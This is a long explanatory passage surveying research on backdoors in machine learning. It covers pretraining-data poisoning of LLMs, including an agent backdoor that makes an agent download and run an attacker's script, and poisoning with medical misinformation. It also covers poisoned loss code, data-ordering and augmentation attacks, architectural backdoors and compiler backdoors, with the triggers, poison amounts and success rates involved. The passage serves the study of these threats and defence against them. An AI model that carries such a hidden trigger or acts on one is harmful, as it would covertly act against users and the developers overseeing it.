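In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poison. In post-training, the models learned first to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The attacker knew neither the model's design nor the format of its conversations, so the poisoned documents imitated the chat formats of other assistants.

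| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the user's or developer's private text | Yes | In models above 1 billion weights, more text leaked than when a handwritten attack targeted clean models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

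Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn to obey harmful requests on cue. The poison did have some effect, since the answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present. A remark by Souly and colleagues points to another possible cause. A pretrained model continues a harmful request with harmful text even without the trigger, because it simply predicts text, so training on the poisoned documents does little to link obedience to the trigger. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, the matching refusals created that link, because only the trigger distinguished the requests the model was trained to obey from those it was trained to refuse.

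Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. The effect clearly survived post-training when 0.001 per cent of the corpus was poisoned (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001 per cent (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 168,000 (100 documents). These thresholds are close, even though the two teams used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus made the difference.

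### How clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean web text, and the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. In one test, it faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of further updates, so each equal drop took more updates than the last. The speed also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models whose backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at first. In the Llama experiment, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

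The researchers then imitated safety training, with German answers standing in for harmful ones, by training the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 removed the backdoor almost completely from Pythia. This test favours the defender because the clean examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose counterexamples so well.

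Souly and colleagues state that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, but later work sometimes cites them as if they had. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that the earlier backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. That is true of most of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, but not of the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

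Different stages of post-training may have different effects. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed models that already had a fully effective backdoor while a developer trained them as agents:

| Weights | Ordinary backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | Backdoor designed to last, after supervised fine-tuning | Backdoor designed to last, after reinforcement learning |
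|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 37% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks instead of showing it answers to copy, left the more durable backdoors almost unchanged. It weakened one ordinary backdoor, in the 7-billion-weight model, from 20 to 2 per cent. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, which would explain why it doesn't reliably erase a hidden one.

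### An agent that runs the attacker's command

An attacker gains more from a backdoor in an agent that can run commands on a user's computer than from one that makes a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested whether web text alone could plant such a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 family and 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

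Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. The models learned first from about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general answers and safe behaviour, then from preference pairs about safety, and finally through reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths can occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker need not add anything when the agent is used. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents.

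They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like the documents of Zhang and colleagues. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software change. With the company-name trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts when poisoned with the prose, and on 3.2 per cent when poisoned with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent learns the rule as a fact from the prose and can then apply it in a conversation format that was absent from the poison.

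The table gives results for the prose version after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Weights | Company name in path: at least once in 32 tries | Company name: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
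| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the 32 tries on the grounds that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But with the rare string, only 10.5 per cent of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had a 1.8 per cent chance of success on each try, about 44 per cent would have done so. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts.

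Results also varied widely between the runs behind these averages. For the company name, the three runs with the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. Only the 4-billion-weight model was consistent, at 87.9 to 96.7 per cent.

Clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With the company-name trigger, the 32-try figure was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Before post-training, it had averaged 30.2 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format, which made the hidden behaviour easier to trigger. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed most of the effect.

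Without a trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally. After post-training, they never issued the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary shell requests. When the rare-string trigger was removed from its test prompts or replaced with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of outputs. The poisoned models also scored about the same as untampered ones on general benchmarks. At 4 billion weights, the average score after pretraining was 58.5 per cent with poison and 58.3 per cent without.

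Untampered models never issued the command either, even with the trigger present. This is a weak control, because the command had to include the attacker's web address, which an untampered model had never seen. The more informative control removes only the trigger from the prompt, but Hu and colleagues report it only for the rare string.

The company-name prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. The researchers deliberately excluded such requests from the rare-string tests because the requests might have set off the behaviour without the trigger. The gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may therefore come partly from the kind of request rather than the trigger. Testing the same setup requests with another company's name would show whether it does.

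### Count or share?

Hu and colleagues used far more poison in their main experiment than Souly and colleagues did. A share of 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times Souly's 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with the prose documents and one training run for each setting. The following results are for the rare string, again after all post-training:

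| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

At 0.0005 per cent, the poison came to 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough to cause gibberish output. With the trigger, the command appeared at least once for 14 of 1,000 prompts, but in only 0.07 per cent of individual attempts. It never appeared when the same prompts lacked the trigger, so the backdoor probably remained, but an attacker could not rely on it. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size and with both triggers.

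That last result conflicts with Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents less directly than it appears to, because the experiments used different amounts of poisoned text and different tasks. Hu's documents had only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of Souly's amount. Hu's agents also had to reproduce an exact command after extensive post-training, whereas Souly's models only had to produce random text straight after pretraining. The comparison suggests that the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

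The experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for the agent backdoor, because the corpus stayed the same size in the three runs with 100 billion tokens, so both fell together. Separating them requires holding the number constant while the corpus grows, as Souly and colleagues did.

The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest to separating the effects of count and share, but their results fit neither explanation. The success rate was 0.6 per cent at the highest share, 20.8 per cent at the middle one and 0.8 per cent at the lowest. If only count mattered, the three rates should be similar, and if only share mattered, they should fall as the share falls. Model size also varied, and each setting had only one run. Three otherwise identical runs with the largest model at a share of 0.1 per cent had success rates ranging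 from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

### Poison that competes with true statements

The case that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, is weaker when the attacker wants to change what a model says about a common subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They used another language model to write false medical articles and mixed them into the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The attack used no trigger, because the false advice was meant to reach anyone who asked about the subject.

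The researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens, with false articles making up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the data. They then looked for the smallest harmful amount. In the main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost about US$5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

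According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, Alber and colleagues estimated that the attack would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100 against a larger model, Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens. They multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 because Llama 2's corpus was 20 times as large, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned. If it depended on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

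Here, the effect more plausibly depends on the poisoned documents' share of the training data than on their number. The data contained an average of more than 200,000 mentions of each medical topic in the study, and clean articles about vaccines contradict the false ones. In the ridge-regression example, too, the poison lost most of its effect once the chosen feature was common in clean comments.

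Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, again without a trigger. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 40 tokens per weight. At a fixed poison share of 0.1 per cent, the number of poisoned tokens grew from about 2.6 million to 52 million, but the bias after pretraining stayed roughly the same. If the effect depended on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share, the larger models should have shown more bias, unless the smaller ones were already as biased as they could get or larger models are harder to bias.

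Damage to a model's overall quality also depends on share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on clean text and found an approximate power law:

relative rise in perplexity ≈ *C* × (share of poison)^*a*

Simple theory predicts that *a* is 2. A small share of poison moves the weights in proportion to its size, but the clean loss is flat around its lowest point, so a small move does little harm. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues attribute partly to rare but informative examples in the data. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did. If the law also holds for very small shares, it helps explain how 250 documents can plant a backdoor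 without noticeably changing a model's ordinary performance.

### Larger models

The largest model in Souly's pretraining experiment had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers now pretrain on trillions. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the 250 documents would make up 0.00002 per cent of the tokens, an eighth of the smallest share tested. The required number of documents showed no sign of rising in the experiment, but it could still rise at larger scales.

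The evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In the agent study, the attack succeeded more often on larger models when the corpus and poison were the same. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models with at most 4 billion weights. Even without poison, their largest agent matched the reference shell command exactly on only 11.9 per cent of test requests.

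Graf and colleagues found the opposite after clean supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the planted bias, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. Both results may be right, because other text competes with a bias between well-known companies but not with an exact response to a trigger. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of model size only for attacks that leak private text, to which larger models were more vulnerable.

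These experiments also left out some steps in frontier training, such as a stage between pretraining and post-training in which many developers give more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage affects a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues proposed a direct test in which a developer adds harmless backdoors to a full-size pretraining run, each with a different amount of poison, and checks which still work in the finished model.

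## How can training code plant a backdoor when the data are clean?

An auditor could find even a rare poisoned document in the training data, but code poisoning leaves the stored data untouched. The developers of a website's comment filter write little of their training software themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a typical training system mixes commercial modules and in-house code with open-source projects that dozens of people update. They found that the tests in three popular libraries checked the format of the loss but not its value.

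### The loss

Every weight update follows from the loss, so altering the code that computes it gives an attacker very direct control over what a model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the blind backdoor, changes nothing else. For each batch of comments, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then copies the comments, inserts the trigger, labels the copies harmless and computes the filter's loss on them too. The result is a weighted version of Li and colleagues' two-part sum:

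total loss = *α* × main loss + (1 − *α*) × backdoor loss

The rest of the training software, which the attacker hasn't touched, updates the weights to lower this total. The attacker can also train the model to evade a particular backdoor detector by adding a third part to the total.

The attack is blind because the attacker writes the code before training begins and never sees the training data, the code as it runs or the finished model. The attacker still needs to know the model's task, its likely design and the general kind of data, since white pixels, for example, would make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

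This makes *α* hard to choose. Someone who controlled the training could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to fix the value for a model and dataset they have never seen. If *α* is too high, the filter doesn't learn the backdoor, and if *α* is too low, the filter gets worse at its normal task and the owner may notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that perhaps no fixed value gives the best balance between two conflicting tasks.

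Their code therefore chooses *α* during training. It computes a separate gradient for each loss and picks the *α* between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible:

choose *α* to minimise ‖*α* × main gradient + (1 − *α*) × backdoor gradient‖²

Suppose the model has two weights, the main gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 3). Weighting them by *α* and 1 − *α* gives a combined gradient with squared length *α*² + 9(1 − *α*)². This is lowest at *α* = 0.9, where the combined gradient is (0.9, 0.3). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate, since 0.9 × 1 and 0.3 × 3 are both 0.9. With *α* fixed at 0.5, the combined gradient would be (0.5, 1.5), and the backdoor loss would fall nine times as fast as the main loss. Minimizing the length gives the smaller gradient the larger weight, so neither task dominates the update.

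Self-balancing weights gave a modest benefit in the one direct comparison. The researchers trained a model to read two-digit numbers, with one backdoor that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. With three equal fixed weights, the model read 94.5 per cent of ordinary numbers correctly, and the backdoors worked 93 to 94 per cent of the time. With self-balancing weights, the figures were 96.0 per cent and just over 95 per cent. Equal weights worked quite well here, but a blind attacker cannot find out whether they will work elsewhere.

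The main demonstrations on images covered three kinds of task:

| Normal task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Accuracy on the normal task, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Single pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
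| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | Single pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

The backdoors in the last two rows do more than force one fixed answer. Given a picture of 73 with the multiplication trigger, the model multiplies the digits and outputs 21. The face-counting model, which an owner might install to measure how busy a room is, identifies the people in the picture when its trigger is present. For this attack, the code must also determine who appears in each training photograph, either from the file's metadata or by running its own face classifier.

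The attack slows training. A batch normally needs one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The full attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes, for a total of five. An attacker can reduce this extra computation by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning, or by attacking only some batches. In the film-review experiment, attacking a tenth of the batches and replacing half the examples in each reduced the extra time and memory considerably. Accuracy on ordinary reviews ranged from 90.4 to 91.2 per cent, compared with 90.7 to 91.4 per cent without the attack. To notice the remaining slowdown, an owner would have to know how long training should take, which varies with hardware and batch size.

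Code poisoning can also defeat a defence that works against poisoned data. The defence limits how far unusual examples can move the weights and adds random noise to each update, which relies on poisoned examples being rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made it strong enough to stop an attack that poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. Their altered loss still planted a backdoor that worked 99 per cent of the time, because it applied to every batch.

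An auditor of the data would see clean comments with correct labels. The triggered copies exist only in memory while the software processes a batch, so even a log of every comment that entered the training loop would look normal. However, the extra forward pass changes the sequence of calculations, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest comparing that sequence with a signed reference copy at every update.

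### The order of examples

Even with an honest loss, the result of training depends on the order of the examples. Take a model with one weight, *w*, and two training examples. The first has the loss (*w* − 1)², which pulls *w* towards +1, and the second has the loss (*w* + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. The total loss is lowest at *w* = 0. Training starts there, with a step size of 0.25:

| Order | After the first update | After the second update |
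|---|---|---|
| +1, then −1 | 0 − 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25 |
| −1, then +1 | 0 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.25 × (−3) = +0.25 |

The data are the same in both rows, but *w* ends up on the side of whichever example came last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a general formula for this effect:

final weights ≈ starting weights − step size × (sum of all gradients) + step size² × (sum over all pairs of curvature of the later loss × gradient of the earlier one)

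The formula uses every gradient and curvature at the starting weights. Curvature is the rate at which a gradient changes, which is 2 for both examples here. The first sum is −2 + 2 = 0 in any order, so order affects the result only through the second sum. For +1 followed by −1, the second sum is 0.25² × 2 × (−2) = −0.25, which is the whole result. With a step size of 0.025, it is only −0.0025, but real training runs contain many pairs of batches.

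Training software normally shuffles the examples so that their order doesn't systematically affect the model. Shumailov and colleagues replaced the random order with one chosen by an attacker, who needs no access to the model. Malicious code monitors the batches during the first pass through the data and trains a small substitute model on them. It then uses the substitute to estimate the loss on each example and sorts the examples accordingly, for instance from easy to hard. This code could be in the training software, the operating system, or the disk that supplies the files.

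They tried rearranging whole batches and regrouping the examples into different batches. The table shows test accuracy across four sorting rules:

| Data | Normal order | Whole batches rearranged | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

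These are the best accuracies each model reached. When the researchers regrouped pictures, accuracy peaked in the first pass, before the attack started, then fell to about the level of guessing. Rearranging whole batches was much less effective when the software resampled the data for each pass, lowering accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points on either set of pictures. It did almost no harm with news articles, which are the closest of the three to online comments.

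An owner would notice if a filter stopped working. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor by first calculating the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled pictures would produce. They drew 300 random groups of clean pictures and trained the model on the group whose gradient was closest to it. This resembles Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, except that the attacker searches for suitable pictures instead of altering them.

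The results varied widely with the trigger, the batch size and the attacker's access:

| Trigger | Access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | The model itself | 91% ± 13 | 77% ± 17 | 69% ± 21 |
| Flag-like pattern | Substitute model | 56% ± 20 | 49% ± 23 | 68% ± 19 |
| Nine white lines | The model itself | 34% ± 7 | 25% ± 4 | 22% ± 4 |
| Nine white lines | Substitute model | 18% ± 4 | 17% ± 5 | 16% ± 4 |

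The figures are attack success rates, with the standard deviation across the classes the attacker might want the model to choose. An untampered model gave the attacker's answer about 10 per cent of the time, so the white lines barely worked without access to the model. Openly poisoned pictures reached over 99 per cent. The 91 and 68 per cent quoted in the paper's summary are the best results for each kind of access. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed near its normal level of about 80 per cent.

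The backdoor is less striking than one planted by reordering alone, because the attack also repeats some pictures and leaves others out. The malicious batches came at the end of training, so the results don't show how long the backdoor would have survived further normal training.

An auditor would find a complete set of genuine, correctly labeled examples. A log of the batches might reveal the repeated pictures, but an attack that only reorders the examples uses each one once per pass, as an ordinary random shuffle does. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to show where the randomness that selects their batches comes from.

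### Data augmentation and random numbers

Many pipelines also change the examples on purpose. Data augmentation randomly flips, crops or recolours pictures during training so that the model learns to ignore such differences. For text, it might drop a word or substitute a synonym. An attacker can exploit this code because people expect it to alter examples.

In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors this way with three methods. The simplest adds a trigger to some pictures and changes their labels as they pass through the pipeline. It usually brought the attack success rate close to 100 per cent and changed clean accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Another method uses a generative model meant to produce new variations of each training picture. Given a handwritten 1, the malicious version sometimes produces a 0 with the trigger, and the pipeline gives it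 the original label, 1, so the label is wrong even though the code never changed it. The third method manipulates the random settings of ordinary augmentations and adds no trigger to the pictures.

*Flareon* (2022), which a journal published in January 2026, describes an attack that makes a small change to the augmentation code and leaves the labels and the loss alone. The altered code warps pictures slightly, using a different warp for each class. A picture of a dog gets the dog warp and keeps the label "dog", so the model learns to treat that warp as evidence of a dog. The attacker can later apply the dog warp to a picture of a cat to get the answer "dog", or use another class's warp to get that class as the answer. A comparable attack on a comment filter might insert a rare phrase into harmless comments only.

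The attack warps about 80 per cent of each batch. It probably needs to warp so many images because a picture of a dog already contains plenty of evidence for its label, so the model can learn to predict the label without using the warp. An attacker who could only alter the stored data would have to change most of the dataset to get the same effect. Unlike a blind backdoor, the attack needs no extra forward or backward passes, because it replaces examples instead of adding copies.

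An auditor who inspected the stored files would see none of this. Saving the batches after augmentation would expose the wrong labels in Rance and colleagues' simplest attack. Saved batches from *Flareon* would be harder to judge because they would contain slightly distorted pictures with correct labels, as augmentation normally produces.

Augmentation and shuffling rely on random numbers, which an attacker can target. Computers usually produce them with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined popular machine-learning frameworks and found some that took the seed from a fixed piece of text or the system clock. If the seed is the time in whole seconds, someone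 who knows the day training began has only 86,400 possibilities to try.

To change the model, an attacker has to control the seed or replace the generator (for example, by compromising a library), not just predict the sequence. Prabhu and colleagues list possible attacks at each stage. The attacker could keep certain examples out of training when the software divides the data, or make the starting weights identical, so that they all receive the same gradients and the network can't learn distinct features. Both attacks damage the model without planting a backdoor. For backdoors, the researchers point to attacks on batch selection and augmentation, where the random numbers determine which examples the model receives and how the software changes them.

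*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates an attack that works entirely through the random number generator. The attack targets randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. This technique can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, provided the noise follows the right distribution. By changing the noise very slightly, an attacker can falsify the certificate and make a fragile model look robust. Standard randomness tests suggested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology failed to detect the attack. It planted no trigger in the model, so it was not a backdoor, but it showed that a generator can pass such tests even after an attacker has tampered with it.

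Tests of this kind check a stream of numbers for statistical patterns, but they can't establish that nobody chose the stream in advance. Auditing the data would reveal even less, because every stored example is genuine.

### The model's architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Developers often copy the code that defines it from a public project and train their own weights. Discarding the original weights removes any backdoor hidden in them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) put the backdoor in the architecture instead.

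They added a path that runs from the original picture to a layer near the end of the network. The path contains a detector made of fixed calculations, with no weights for training to adjust. For an ordinary picture, the detector should produce zero and the network should work as usual. When the trigger is present, it produces a very large number that overwhelms the later layers. In simplified form:

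signal to the later layers = normal signal + detector output

Retraining cannot remove this path, because training changes weights and the path has none. The later layers have weights and could in principle learn to cancel the detector's output. But if the detector produces zero for every training picture, the added path has no effect on the loss, so the gradients do not adjust the later layers to cancel it. For the same reason, training did not counteract the effect of the rare symbol in the ridge-regression example.

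The argument fails if ordinary pictures trigger the detector. The first design detected a small white square, which also occurs in ordinary pictures. The model could therefore learn to counteract the backdoor during training, and its accuracy fell. The improved design detects a tiny checkerboard. It computes one number that is large when a patch contains white pixels and another that is large when the patch contains black pixels, then multiplies them, so the product is large only when both are present.

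In tests of a backdoor built into the model's architecture, the trigger reduced accuracy on pictures in ten classes from 80.2 to 10.0 per cent, the level of random guessing, when the victim used the attacker's model unchanged. A backdoor planted by poisoning the data was equally effective. When the victim fine-tuned a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the architectural backdoor remained. The poisoned-data backdoor faded gradually, and a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the data.

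In the hardest test, repeated 50 times, the victim reset all the weights and trained the network on a new task, recognising the faces of 12 celebrities. As expected, the backdoors in the weights no longer had any effect. The architectural backdoor, when triggered, still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. It also modestly lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

The attacker could cause errors but could not choose which ones. In one retrained network, the trigger caused every face to be classified as Will Smith, an answer nobody had selected. The large number from the detector passes through layers whose weights the attacker doesn't know, and the architecture treats all possible answers alike, so the answer depends on the weights. During fine-tuning on traffic signs, the answer sometimes changed as the weights changed. In a comment filter, such a trigger might let abuse through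 after one training run and block it after the next.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that a targeted version of the backdoor needs some asymmetry, such as a connection that affects one output differently from the others, or several triggers. The attacker would also need to know which output the victim will use for "harmless".

They also tried to find backdoored architectures automatically, by modifying a standard search program to favour designs that did worse on triggered pictures. The search produced a measurable effect, but it was too small to change many answers, and further training erased it within a few passes. The researchers blame the limited set of designs available to the program. The failure also fits their explanation that the handmade backdoor lasts because it depends on a path that training can't alter or learn to cancel.

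Later work removed some of these limits. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) replaces the fixed trigger with a generator that makes a different trigger for each input, because many defences look for one pattern that works on every input. It describes the earlier attack as needing poisoned training data to activate the detector, which doesn't match the retraining experiments, where the victim trained honestly. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks of more than one design have kept working after full retraining.

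Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, gave the attacker a choice of behaviour. They worked with models that answer questions about pictures. To make a model refuse harmless questions, they ran it on 32 requests that it refused and 32 ordinary ones, and compared its average internal numbers at one layer:

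steering direction = strength × (average for refused requests − average for ordinary requests)

They stored this direction in the model and added a detector with no trainable weights. When the trigger word appears in a question, the detector adds the direction to the model's internal numbers, which pushes the model towards refusing; otherwise it adds zero. In tests on two models and two sets of questions, the trigger caused refusals 98.7 to 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean questions did not change. The same method can make a model name a particular brand of car whatever the picture shows. A similar attack could work on a filter built on a language model, using a direction from "harmful" to "harmless".

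Briglia and colleagues' attack lets the attacker choose the answer, but it relies on a direction calculated from one set of trained weights. The detector should keep working after fine-tuning, since training can't adjust it. If the network were trained again from random weights, however, it would arrange its internal numbers differently, and the stored direction would probably lose its meaning. The attack is therefore suited to victims who download a finished model and adapt it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' backdoor also works against victims who keep only the architecture, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the answer.

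An auditor of the data would see nothing unusual in either case. The website could collect every comment itself, check every label and write its own training loop, and still build the backdoor into its filter by copying the model's definition. Someone who read that definition could look for a path that links the input directly to a late layer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues consider such a path a reason to reject an architecture.

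## How can a compiler plant a backdoor in a correctly trained model?

Suppose the website has checked its comments, its training code and its model's definition, and has trained a filter with no hidden faults. Its servers run a program that a compiler produced from that filter, and the program may behave differently from the filter the engineers tested.

### A compiler that copied its own backdoor

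This problem is much older than deep learning. An ordinary compiler translates human-readable source code into machine code that a processor can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler for the Unix operating system. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added code that also accepted a particular password he knew. He could then log in as any user.

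Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found this change, so Thompson added a second one. It made the compiler recognise when it was compiling its own source code and insert both changes into the new copy. He compiled this version once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source. Every later compiler built with the installed one also contained them, and the password program kept its backdoor with "no trace in source anywhere".

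The trick works because a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Thompson's harmless example is a symbol that stands for a special character. The first time, a programmer has to write the character's number into the compiler's source. Once that version is installed, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, because the compiler already translates the symbol into the number. After that, the number exists only in machine code, and each version of the compiler builds it into the next.

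Thompson really did this. According to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that reproduces his program, he had finished it by June 1975 in 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. He got another Unix group to copy the altered compiler. The group noticed the problem only because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. They eventually ended up with a clean version but, by Thompson's account, never found the cause.

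### From a trained model to machine code

A deep-learning compiler starts from a trained model instead of source code. Its front end turns the model into a computation graph, a diagram of the operations and the numbers that pass between them, and then simplifies the graph, often by merging neighbouring operations so that the processor doesn't have to store and fetch the results in between. The back end then determines how particular hardware will carry out each operation, such as how to divide a long sum among processor cores, and produces the machine code.

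Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of merging. (They are not the team behind the 2017 face-recognition attack.) One operation multiplies the input by 0.1 and adds 0.3. The next subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces both operations with one:

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 → 0.1*x* + 0.2

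Developers compile models to make them faster, and because phones often can't run the original version. The compiled model may be a single file of machine code in which the graph is no longer visible. An engineer would find a suspicious path much harder to spot there than in the model's definition.

### A malicious compiler

Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used open-source deep-learning compiler, to add a branch to every model it compiles. Their attack, ImpNet, first appeared in 2022, and a conference published it in 2024. The branch reads the input directly and checks it for a trigger. In simplified form, the compiled program computes:

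output = (1 − *d*) × model's output + *d* × attacker's output

Here *d* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the text example, the trigger makes a harmful-content detector label a bomb threat as harmless.

The branch resembles the architectural backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues, but it replaces the final output, so the attacker can choose any answer. If the website retrains its filter and compiles it again with the same compiler, the new version has the backdoor too.

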